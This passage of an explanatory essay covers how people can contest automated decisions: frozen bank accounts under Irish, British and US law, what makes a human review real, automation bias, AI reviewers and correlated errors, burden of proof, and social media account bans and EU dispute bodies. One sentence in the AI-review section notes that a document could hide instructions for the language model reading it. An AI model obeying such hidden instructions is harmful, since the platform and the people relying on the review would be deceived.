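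Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application for credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the act's regulation, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A similar rule would help a student accused on the basis of an AI detector's percentage. The act doesn't apply to a dispute about a current account unless it involves an overdraft or some other form of credit.

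California has gone further with regulations under its consumer privacy act. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in a significant decision must tell people beforehand and explain the logic on request. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision (there are some exceptions for hiring and work). Significant decisions include providing or denying a bank account, so the regulations cover Owen's kind of problem. But they mostly don't help him, because the privacy act exempts personal data that banks collect under the main federal law on financial privacy, which includes most of his bank's records about him.

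Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that would have given people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Before it took effect, lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower act. The new act broadly keeps the rights to an explanation after an adverse outcome, to correct false data and to request human review, but it drops much of what the first version required of companies in advance. It starts on 1 January 2027, so people in Colorado can't use these rights yet.

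### One frozen account under three legal systems

Suppose three men called Owen Tranter live in Dublin, Leeds and Denver. Each sells a van and pays for a workshop on the same Friday, and by Saturday his bank has frozen his account. On Tuesday a second bank turns each of them down because of a marker on his record.

| | Dublin | Leeds | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to contest the freeze | If it was solely automated, though a fraud law may set different safeguards | If no human was meaningfully involved | None in general |
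| Explanation of the freeze | Which data the bank used and how, normally within a month | Information about the decision, less what would hinder crime detection | None under the credit laws |
| After the second bank's refusal | Can ask both banks and the blacklist for his data | Can ask both banks and the blacklist for his data | Notice naming the agency, a free report and a dispute, if the marker was in a consumer report |
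| Outside help | Ombudsman, data protection authority or court | Ombudsman, data protection regulator or court | Complaint to a banking regulator, then court or arbitration |

The Owen in Dublin should first ask whether a person made the decision. If nobody did, and the bank relies on its contract with him, he can send in his receipt and demand that a human look at it. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, he can also request the data and logic behind the freeze, though the bank may take a month to reply. The AI Act gives him no rights here. EU payments law may be quicker. It requires a bank that blocks a card or online access for suspected fraud to give its reasons by the time of the block or immediately afterwards, unless that would compromise security or break another law.

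Owen's position should improve on 10 July 2027, when a new EU regulation on money laundering starts to apply. Banks that use automated systems for their customer checks will need meaningful human intervention before they refuse or end a customer relationship, and the customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision. The rule would clearly cover the closure of Owen's account, but it might not cover a freeze of a few days.

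In Leeds the bank can't use a fraud law to avoid the safeguards, so Owen's rights depend on what the analyst did on Friday night. If the analyst studied the payments for half an hour, Owen loses the right to contest the freeze under data protection law. He can still complain to the bank, which has 15 working days to answer most complaints about payments and eight weeks to answer others. He can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can consider whether the bank treated him fairly, however it reached its decision, and the ombudsman's decision binds the bank if Owen accepts it. For a British customer, this is probably more useful than the right to contest an automated decision, because the bank can't avoid it by having an analyst review the case.

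The Owen in Denver has little legal recourse against the first bank. It acted on its own records, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't help, and he wasn't asking for credit. He has the account agreement, but the bank wrote it, and it may require him to use private arbitration. He may be better placed than the other two Owens to challenge the second bank's refusal. If that bank got the marker from a consumer reporting agency, as is common for current accounts in the United States, it has to name the agency without being asked. The agency then has 30 days to verify the marker or delete it. In Dublin or Leeds, he might have to work out for himself that a blacklist was involved.

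In all three places, the bank may also have reported Owen to the authorities on suspicion of money laundering, and the law restricts what it may tell him about the report. In Britain, a bank that has asked the National Crime Agency for consent to release the money may have to hold it for seven working days, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses. An employee who tells Owen about the report during that time may commit a crime if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The employee can still ask him what the £6,400 was for, and he can send the receipt.

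## What makes a review more than a repeat of the first decision

Owen sends the receipt on Monday. On Wednesday the bank replies, "We have carefully reviewed your case and our decision remains the same." Owen can't tell what the review involved, because the bank would send the same letter whether an employee phoned the man who bought the van and found a reason to doubt the sale, or just opened the file, saw a score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, and closed it again.

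### Five conditions for a real review

A review is more than a repeat of the first decision if it meets five conditions:

1. Someone other than the original decision maker carries it out.
2. The reviewer can see the evidence as well as the result.
3. The flagged person can give their own account and add evidence.
4. The reviewer has the power to reverse the decision.
5. The reviewer gives reasons for the result.

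Suppose the analyst who confirmed Owen's flag on Friday night also handles his appeal. She has to decide whether she made a mistake, and even if she is honest, she will probably read the payments the same way again. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite earlier research in which people saw appealing to the same decision maker as less fair than appealing to a new one.

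A new reviewer doesn't help much if she sees only the score, because she can then just confirm that 0.83 is more than 0.80. She needs the two fraud reports, with their addresses, to notice the namesake. She also needs to hear from Owen. If the appeal form offers a menu of reasons and no way to attach a file, he can't submit his receipt, and she will tend to reach the same conclusion as the classifier because she has the same facts.

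Reviewers can have all the evidence and still lack the power to act on it. Lyons and colleagues describe two kinds of review in Australian administrative law. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a fresh decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision-making process was lawful. If it wasn't, the court can order the original decision maker to decide again. If the bank's reviewers are only allowed to check the procedure, they will uphold Owen's freeze.

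Even a merits reviewer usually has to apply the bank's own rule. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, and discussed with them a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm. The experts stressed that explanations and challenges achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. So a reviewer who keeps hearing that the rule is unfair needs a way to reach whoever can change it.

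A flagged person who is given reasons can respond to them. If the bank writes that the receipt is dated two days after the payment, Owen can explain that he wrote it when the buyer collected the van. A reviewer who must give reasons will also find it harder to ignore the receipt, since she has to write something about it. Many people get no answer at all. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which 230 had appealed against a platform's decision. Some complained that they never got a reply, and others that no human was involved. Another 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they didn't expect a response.

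Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, part of a scheme for grading technology companies, covers some of the same points. For example, it checks whether a company discloses that appeals go to a human reviewer who wasn't involved in the original action, and that users can add information. These are good criteria, but they test what companies publish, so a company could score well even if its reviewers never look at the information users add.

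### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output less carefully. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Owen's reviewer would make the second mistake if she had a genuine receipt in front of her but upheld the freeze because of the score.

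An AI's suggestion can strongly affect a person's judgment. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82% to under half.

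People also defer to language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that got sound advice on every case scored 85%, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. Nobody worked without advice, so some of that gap may come from the sound advice helping the first group. Diagnosing a patient also differs from hearing an appeal, so neither experiment shows how often a bank's reviewers would miss a wrongful freeze.

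In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking whether it works. Of the 41 laws, bills and other policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

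Some of Green's examples show people trusting the machine too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Other examples show people making decisions worse by overruling the machine. US judges, for instance, often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto junior staff. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

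Green acknowledges some evidence on the other side. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each case. They overrode many of the mistaken scores, probably partly because they also knew what the caller had told them.

Much of Green's evidence is about people who work alongside an algorithm and hear nothing from the person concerned. The analyst who clicked "confirm" on Friday night was in that position, which is a good reason not to count her click as a safeguard. The reviewer on Monday has a receipt that wasn't in the classifier's data, so she can judge the receipt without having to judge the classifier. Green is sceptical of this kind of review too, partly because people have to ask for it after the harm has begun and many lack the means or the knowledge to do so. The low appeal rates on platforms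 suggest he is right about that.

A bank could reduce automation bias by having reviewers read the customer's explanation and write down a provisional view before they see the score. It could also test how often reviewers miss errors by mixing flags it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, with the kind of evidence real customers send. If reviewers reverse 60 out of 100 of these flags, they miss roughly 40% of such errors.

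### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right answer

Most experiments on appeals ask people whether a process seems fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. Each person read one of 24 versions, which varied in whether the bank explained the rejection, whether a human oversaw the system, whether and how Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

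People rated the procedure as fairer when it allowed the result to be contested. The effect was fairly large, accounting for 14% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.14). Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight has no effect as if it has one.

Part of the effect of appeals follows almost by definition, though. Of the seven items averaged into the fairness rating, the one that rose most was about whether a wrong outcome could be corrected, which is what an appeal is for. The item about voice, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. People thought an appeal gave Kim more of a say, but still not much of one.

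*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. No form of appeal made people rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the aim of moderating content, to automation and to the system's inconsistency. An appeal about one post can't resolve these broader complaints. Yurrita and colleagues may also have found different results because they asked separately about the procedure, including whether mistakes could be corrected.

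Who reviews a decision also seems to matter to people. In an experiment published in 2022 by Lyons and colleagues, people choosing between review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suspected that people prefer human reviewers because they expect humans to be easier to influence. In line with this, participants with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued interacting with a reviewer because it let them influence the result and helped make sure the reviewer understood them.

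Those two benefits affect accuracy differently. If the reviewer understands Owen's situation, she is more likely to get his case right. But the chance to influence her is just as useful to a thief with a convincing story, so it doesn't by itself make her decisions more accurate.

People don't always insist on a human. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey experiment on choosing a decision maker, in which 61% of respondents picked the algorithm when it cost less or offered more, compared with 43% when it was equal to the human. More people picked the human as the stakes rose. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city's system for detecting illegal holiday lets. Respondents rated a human working with AI as more able and more benevolent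 than AI alone, and they tended to see the deciders they rated as more able as fairer. This result favours human involvement more than the loan experiment did, so the question is still open.

None of these experiments measured whether an appeal led to the right answer. Yurrita's participants knew that Kim could contest the rejection, but not whether such appeals ever succeeded, so a bank might get the same improvement in ratings from an appeal process that never reverses a decision. Conversely, Owen would probably be delighted with a program that found his van in the vehicle register and unfroze his account within minutes, even though it gave him no voice. A bank should therefore measure accuracy and satisfaction separately, especially since people tend to rate a process as fairer when they like the outcome.

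### When the reviewer is another AI system

Human review is slow and expensive, so companies have begun to hand some of it to AI, as Meta has with appeals against account bans. Lyons and colleagues point out that existing review processes were designed to catch human errors, and that few of the Australian submissions considered whether those processes suit algorithmic errors. An AI reviewer might be better at finding some kinds of error, or it might repeat the first decision.

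The outcome depends on how often the second system repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 innocent customers appeal, and the bank passes their cases to a second system that, like the first, wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. If its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would repeat one of the 1,000 flags and clear 999 people. If it repeats 90% of the first system's wrong flags, it clears only 100. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so the bank can't use a vendor's accuracy figures to tell which kind of system it is buying. The human reviewers in the earlier example would clear 800, although they would surely make more mistakes than either system if they screened all 10 million accounts.

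Completely unrelated mistakes are unrealistic. Both systems see money arrive from one stranger and leave for another, and neither knows about the van. Similar training probably adds to the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one benchmark, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. (The 60% doesn't carry over to a choice between "guilty" and "innocent", where two wrong answers always match, but the correlation is still a bad sign for anyone who wants one model to check another.)

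This suggests that new evidence will usually help more than a new model. A language model that can read Owen's receipt and check the van's details in the register has a good chance of clearing him, even if it is closely related to the one that flagged him. A completely different model is unlikely to clear him if it reads only the bank's file.

Tennis is a favourable case for machine review because the reviewer collects its own evidence. Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with cameras, can check an umpire's call with a combination of speed and accuracy that no human reviewer could match. But *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) finds that umpires also make different first calls once the machine can overrule them. It explains that accurate review can shift the point at which someone makes a call, replacing some kinds of error with others. The tennis data can't show whether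 a human reviewer would have had the same effect. A bank with fast, cheap review might likewise start to flag customers more freely and rely on the review to sort them out. More innocent people would then have their accounts frozen, though each freeze would be shorter.

The best argument for AI review is that it can cover every flagged case. In the earlier example, most of the innocent people never appealed, so no human reviewer saw their cases. Suppose an AI system instead contacts all 19,490 flagged people, asks each what the money was for and checks the answers. Suppose also that it is a much worse reviewer than the humans, recognising only 40% of the innocent and wrongly clearing 10% of the offenders.

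| | Human review of appeals | AI review of every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 2,473 | 19,490 |
| Innocent people cleared | 1,598 | 3,996 |
| Offenders cleared | about 48 | 950 |

The AI system clears about 2,400 more innocent people and 900 more offenders. That is worthwhile unless a cleared offender does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful flag does to an innocent person. A cleared offender could well do more harm than that in payment fraud, but probably not when the system deletes comments.

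AI review can also be more consistent than human review, because its decisions don't depend on how late in a shift it is or who is on duty. But that consistency means a thief who gets one forged receipt accepted can use the same trick repeatedly. A document could also contain hidden instructions to the language model that reads it.

One sensible compromise is to let an AI system clear people by itself but have a human look at every case before a refusal. Innocent people whom the AI fails to clear then still have a chance of being cleared by a human, and the human reviewers spend their time on the harder cases. Under the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints, a platform in the EU could let AI clear people by itself only before they complain, by rechecking the platform's own flags.

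### Who has to prove what

Some cases stay unclear even after a careful review. Suppose Owen has lost the receipt and the buyer doesn't answer the phone. The burden of proof then determines who loses, and the standard of proof determines how sure the reviewer has to be. If Owen bears the burden, the freeze continues, but if the bank bears it, the freeze ends unless the bank can show he was passing on stolen money.

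The bank should bear the burden of proof, as US consumer reporting agencies and universities in England and Wales already do. The bank made the accusation, and an innocent person often can't prove that something never happened.

A bank has no way of finding a receipt in a customer's kitchen, so it is justified in asking Owen to respond once it has told him what it thinks he did and on what evidence. After he responds, the bank must again show that the accusation stands. If the bank sends an outside reviewer no evidence, the reviewer may issue a default decision, ruling for Owen without looking at the merits.

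Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, which means a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Owen's score of 0.83 alone would meet that standard. But a reviewer who accepts the score as proof will uphold the freeze against every innocent customer with the same score. The bank should therefore have to produce some evidence about the particular case, such as a report from the person whose money was stolen.

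The standard should also rise with the harm a mistake would do. By the rule used earlier for timing, if closing an innocent customer's account is nine times as bad as leaving an offender's open, the bank should be at least 90% sure before closing an account. A two-day hold can be made with much less certainty, while a marker that other banks can see should require more.

Reviewers also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. "His score was high, and he sent the money on within a day" sounds like two reasons to suspect Owen, but the quick payment is part of why his score was high. The same goes for the two fraud reports.

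A missing document should count against someone only to the extent that an innocent person would be likely to have it. Suppose 60% of innocent people who sell a van can produce a receipt and matching purchase papers, and 5% of offenders can produce convincing forgeries. If the reviewer takes Owen's score of 0.83 at face value, the odds that he is guilty are 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. If he sends the papers, she multiplies those odds by 5/60, and the probability of guilt falls to 29%. If he can't, she multiplies them by 95/40, and it rises to 92%. But the probability should not change when a host who never let her home has no document to send, because no innocent host in her position would have one.

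## Appeals against account bans

Unlike a bank customer who has lost a receipt, a banned social media user may never have had the evidence. The platform holds the post that led to the ban and the list of earlier violations, and the ban can lock the user out of both. Suppose Instagram bans the account where Owen posts videos of pianos he has repaired. He needs to know which video led to the ban before he can defend it, but he can no longer open the account to check.

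### From a first strike to a permanent ban

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has two routes to a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes both. (Meta set up the board as an independent body to review its moderation decisions.)

In the slower route, Meta removes a post that breaks a rule and may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring restrictions, such as a block on live broadcasts, and Meta bans the account when it reaches a set number of strikes. Severe strikes have a separate threshold, and all strikes expire after a year.

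The faster route, which the board calls "one and done", takes a single violation that Meta considers "egregious", such as posting child sexual exploitation material or making a credible threat of violence.

A ban for strikes can be wrong even if most of the strikes are right. Suppose a platform bans people at their tenth strike, and 5% of its strikes are mistakes. If the mistakes are random, about 40% of the people it bans have at least one mistaken strike (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so they shouldn't have been banned yet. Real mistakes probably cluster. A nurse who teaches breast self-examination might get the same mistaken strike for nudity again and again, while most users never get a mistaken strike. A reviewer who checks only her latest post could miss that the other nine strikes were wrong too.

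With a one-and-done ban, one mistake is enough, and the user gets no earlier warning that the system misreads their posts.

Users would struggle to work out which penalty they face. Meta says on one page that five strikes may bring a 30-day restriction on posting, and on another it says ten. Neither page makes clear what happens on Instagram, where Meta told the board that it never suspends accounts temporarily for breaking its rules and only blocks live broadcasts for a time before a ban. People with 1,000 followers or fewer can't broadcast live anyway, so they may face no real penalty before they lose their accounts. The board suggests a read-only period before a ban, which seems an obvious improvement.

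A banned user can ask Meta to review the ban. If Meta refuses, people in the EU can go to an outside dispute body or a court. The Oversight Board has no authority to take appeals from banned users, and it considered a ban only because Meta referred one.

### The Oversight Board's first ban case

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and a third abused her in sexual terms. Meta banned the account in 2025. On 4 June 2026 the board upheld the ban because it judged the two bullseye posts to be credible threats to shoot her.

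The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it, so Meta based the ban on the threats. It had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only stopped the man behind the account from broadcasting live, and he carried on posting.

Meta had also failed the journalist. It didn't review either threat promptly, and she got its attention only by complaining to employees she knew, who escalated her complaint twice. After the first review, Meta removed the sexual insult but left the threats up. It banned the man only after the second review. She told the board that he had also stalked her offline, that his followers had threatened her too, and that she had taken security measures that restrict her life. The board notes that someone without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

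The board argues that this delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier action might have given him a chance to change his behaviour. That argument isn't very convincing for someone who had ignored so many warnings, though it would matter for a user who honestly misunderstood a rule. The board heard from the journalist but received no statement from the account holder, so its decision is better evidence of how Meta treats the targets of abuse than of whether a banned user can get a fair hearing.

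More than 750 public comments met the board's terms, and most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke in. People described appeals that Meta rejected within moments, and some found no way to appeal. A few opened new accounts just to pay for Meta's premium support, then lost those too because Meta forbids banned users from opening new accounts.

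These stories can't show what share of bans are wrong, because nobody checked them and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. The board calls the stories anecdotal. But it has heard much the same complaints since 2020, and a person is very unlikely to have read an appeal that was rejected within moments.

Because the case was a pilot, the board made no formal recommendations and instead published principles for the whole industry, which Meta will probably find easier to ignore. Several would help Owen directly:

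- Platforms should publish the number of strikes that leads to a ban.
- Banned users should still be able to see the reasons, their past violations and the state of any appeal.
- An appeal form should let people explain themselves in writing.
- Platforms should give priority to human review in borderline cases, above all for one-and-done bans.
- They should report how many accounts they ban, and under which rule.

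The board also wants platforms to share information about accounts that threaten serious violence. It points out that an appeal that runs the same inputs through the same automated process will produce the same result. Its demand that platforms give reasons for their decisions matches complaints from German users. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's regulator for the Digital Services Act, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most of them about either poorly explained platform decisions or clumsy systems for reporting illegal content.

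### Wrongful bans at Meta

Dellinger (2026) recalls in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that a wave of apparently unjustified bans hit Instagram and Facebook users in 2025, and that many of them blamed AI. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and would handle appeals. Some months later the company laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done that work.

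In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) retells several cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later she received an automated rejection that read, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

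Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. She got the accounts back only after the newspaper stepped in because, like the threatened journalist, she needed someone who could reach the company.

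More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts says the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He says older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

Both claims may be true, but a 13% improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the staff made, and of what kind. Suppose they made 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. The AI would make 870. But if its low cost led Meta to use it for 120,000 decisions, it would make 1,044 mistakes, and more people would be wrongly treated than before. The average also gives a wrongly deleted comment the same weight as a false accusation of child abuse.

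The point about older tools is a fair reply to anyone who blames the new ones for those five bans. But it doesn't explain why a user with a legitimate account needed a newspaper's help to get a mistake corrected, whichever tool made it.

### Discord's reviewers cleared people who stayed banned

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, had people checking its flags. Its safety system compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. In 2026 it began flagging harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. One user reported being permanently banned for child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot, according to Dellinger.

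Similarity matching will always produce some false positives, so Discord intended its system to pause a user's uploads until a member of staff had looked at the image. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company's explanation that a bug banned people instead and stopped the system from lifting the bans automatically. GMX quotes Discord as saying that staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", but the bans stayed in place.

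The reviewers saw the evidence and correctly cleared the accounts, but the accounts stayed banned. This affected around 8,200 accounts between May and about the end of June, and another 200 over a single weekend in early July, after which the company acted. It could have noticed the problem much sooner by counting each day how many accounts its reviewers had cleared and how many of those were still banned.

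The 8,400 wrongful bans amount to about one in 24,000 monthly users, which is a low false-positive rate. But if one user in 100,000 had posted abuse material, there would have been only 2,000 offenders. Even if the system had caught all of them, about four out of five banned users would have been innocent.

Discord's chief technology officer said that all the affected accounts had been restored. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, also carries Discord's statement that the 200 from the last weekend were back. However, X users attached a note to Discord's post disputing the claim that all were restored. Most of the accounts have probably returned, since Discord knew which ones the bug had hit, but no one outside the company has counted them.

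### Taking a ban to Appeals Centre Europe

People in Hanson's position can take the dispute outside the company because they live in the EU. Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin, is one of the nine dispute bodies certified under the Digital Services Act. It is free for users. A grant from the Oversight Board's trust paid for its launch, and platforms pay a fee for each dispute it decides.

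The centre began to accept disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 shows how few of them led to a real review:

| Stage | Disputes about suspended accounts |
|---|---|
| Users asked for a review | more than 14,000 |
| The centre found the dispute eligible | more than 5,000 |
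| The centre saw the evidence and decided | fewer than 150 |
| The centre overturned the ban | about 50 |

Many requests fail at the first step because the centre doesn't cover hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case would have failed on two of these grounds even if she had lived in the EU. The last exclusion is understandable, and presumably exists because a platform can't lawfully send such images out for a second opinion. But it depends on how the platform labels the image, so people wrongly accused of the most serious offence can't get the centre to review the decision. A European whose picture of a chessboard had been mistaken by a classifier for child abuse would be turned away, even though the picture could lawfully be shared for review.

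For an eligible dispute, the centre asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. This works for a ban over a single post, but it's a weak test of a ban based on strikes, because the last post may have broken a rule while several of the earlier strikes were mistakes.

The centre overturned 35% of the bans for which it saw the evidence. It overturned more of the platforms' decisions to remove posts (52%) and to leave up posts that someone had reported (63%). These figures may well not be representative, because the platforms supplied evidence for fewer than 3% of the eligible bans, and those could be the ones they were surest about or the easiest to find. If the figures are roughly representative, Meta and the other platforms make plenty of mistakes in both directions, and the journalist's experience was not a one-off.

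### Why winning by default may change nothing

If the evidence doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It did so in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions on all kinds of dispute, or 72%. Subtracting those about individual posts leaves around 5,000 about suspended accounts.

Default decisions, which users win because the platform hasn't answered, make the overall results look far better for users than they are. Users won 88% of disputes with defaults included, but 59% when Appeals Centre Europe had something to review. The gap is larger for bans. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the ten months to August 2025, gives an overturn rate of more than 90% for suspended accounts, many of them by default. The rate is that high mostly because platforms hadn't answered, so it doesn't show that nine in ten bans were wrong.

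In an ordinary court, people turn up because a party that ignores a claim can lose by default and have the judgment enforced against it. The Appeals Centre's decisions aren't binding, so a platform that ignores its request for evidence can also ignore the decision. The user can win the appeal and still be unable to log in. The centre says it hears from frustrated users in this position every week.

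A default decision also does little to persuade anyone, because it doesn't explain why the post broke no rule. When the centre examines a post and gives its reasons, someone at the platform may read them and agree. In one such case, TikTok had banned a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre found that the video didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out the decision. A default decision is also of little use to the user in court, since nobody has found that the ban was wrong.

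Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding decisions still matter, partly because together they reveal recurring mistakes that regulators can act on. This works well for hate speech left online, where the centre has reviewed more than 1,400 posts, but badly for bans. The 5,000 default decisions don't show which bans were mistaken, although they do show regulators which companies aren't cooperating.

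### Which platforms comply

The Appeals Centre gets no consistent data on what platforms do after it rules. By August 2025 Meta had carried out about 100 of the Centre's reversals, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, routinely asks platforms what they did after its rulings. Its announcement of *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*, an event on its first year of results, lists 8,749 proceedings involving TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. User Rights rejected nearly half of them as inadmissible.

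*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in the 2025 data TikTok ended up doing what User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of disputes, and Meta in about 13%. These figures make platforms look better because they include disputes in which User Rights agreed with the platform and it had nothing to do. Users got what they wanted in 69% of disputes at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

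Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in the system's growth. That interest can't easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, since the same body measured both the same way. The figures cover posts as well as bans, and compliance on bans alone could be different. Still, a user who wins an appeal has a good chance of seeing a result from TikTok but very little chance of seeing one from Meta.

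User Rights also often lacks evidence. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to send the material, it decided 66% without enough information for a full review, nearly always in the user's favor.

User Rights first passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before anyone rules. This step does seem to work, and it settled 35.8% of completed cases. At one platform the share was over half, and at another it was about 2%. A platform that reads the explanation at this stage may not need a ruling, which suggests that its own appeal form should have asked for an explanation.

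### What the platforms say

The most common reason platforms give for not sending the evidence seems to be that they can't find it. Courthouse News reports that TikTok often said this. Platforms have also told the Appeals Centre this about suspended accounts, even when users had supplied all the agreed details for locating the post. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes send the user's profile text instead, which is little use.

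This explanation may be sincere. Eder and colleagues say that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their separate internal systems. Other dispute bodies have met technical obstacles too. Austria's body said a complicated sign-up process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases, and Hungary's body had problems with a platform's submission system throughout 2025. But if Meta really can't find the post that led to a ban, it's unclear what its reviewers looked at when they rejected the appeal.

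A second, legal reason is that some platforms argue that bans for repeatedly sharing material that may break the rules fall outside the dispute bodies' powers. The Appeals Centre says this is wrong. If the platforms were right, users could get an outside opinion on one deleted post but not on losing their whole account over several such posts, which would be strange.

A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the safeguards needed for YouTube to share user data, and that it would send nothing without an agreement that complied with EU privacy law. As a result, the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes by the end of August 2025, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). This privacy objection is reasonable for material that includes other people's messages or faces, but much weaker for a user's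 own video when that user has asked for the review. The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content, though it still maintains that the act doesn't cover comments.

### Giving default decisions some force

One remedy is to make default decisions binding, so that a platform has to restore an account if it can't show why it banned the user. If the 35% overturn rate held for all of the roughly 5,000 suspended accounts whose users won by default, platforms would have to restore about 1,750 wrongly banned accounts and 3,250 rightly banned ones. That would do more good than harm only if a wrongful ban were nearly twice as bad as an offender's return.

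It may well be for nudity, particularly when the account is someone's livelihood, but it clearly isn't for threats. Under a rule like this, the man who put a bullseye on the journalist's face could have got his account back because Meta had mislaid a post. Platforms would presumably get better at finding posts once failing to find them had consequences, so fewer offenders would return than the 3,250 suggests. A safer version would exempt bans for threats of violence. Regulators could also impose a surcharge each time a platform fails to send evidence, which would put pressure on it without restoring anybody's account.

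Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the European Commission are discussing common standards. A useful standard would require a platform that bans someone to save the post, the rule it was judged to break and the user's strike history in one file. The platform's own reviewers could then read the file before deciding an appeal, and it would be ready for an outside body.

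## Fraud markers and other blacklists shared between organisations

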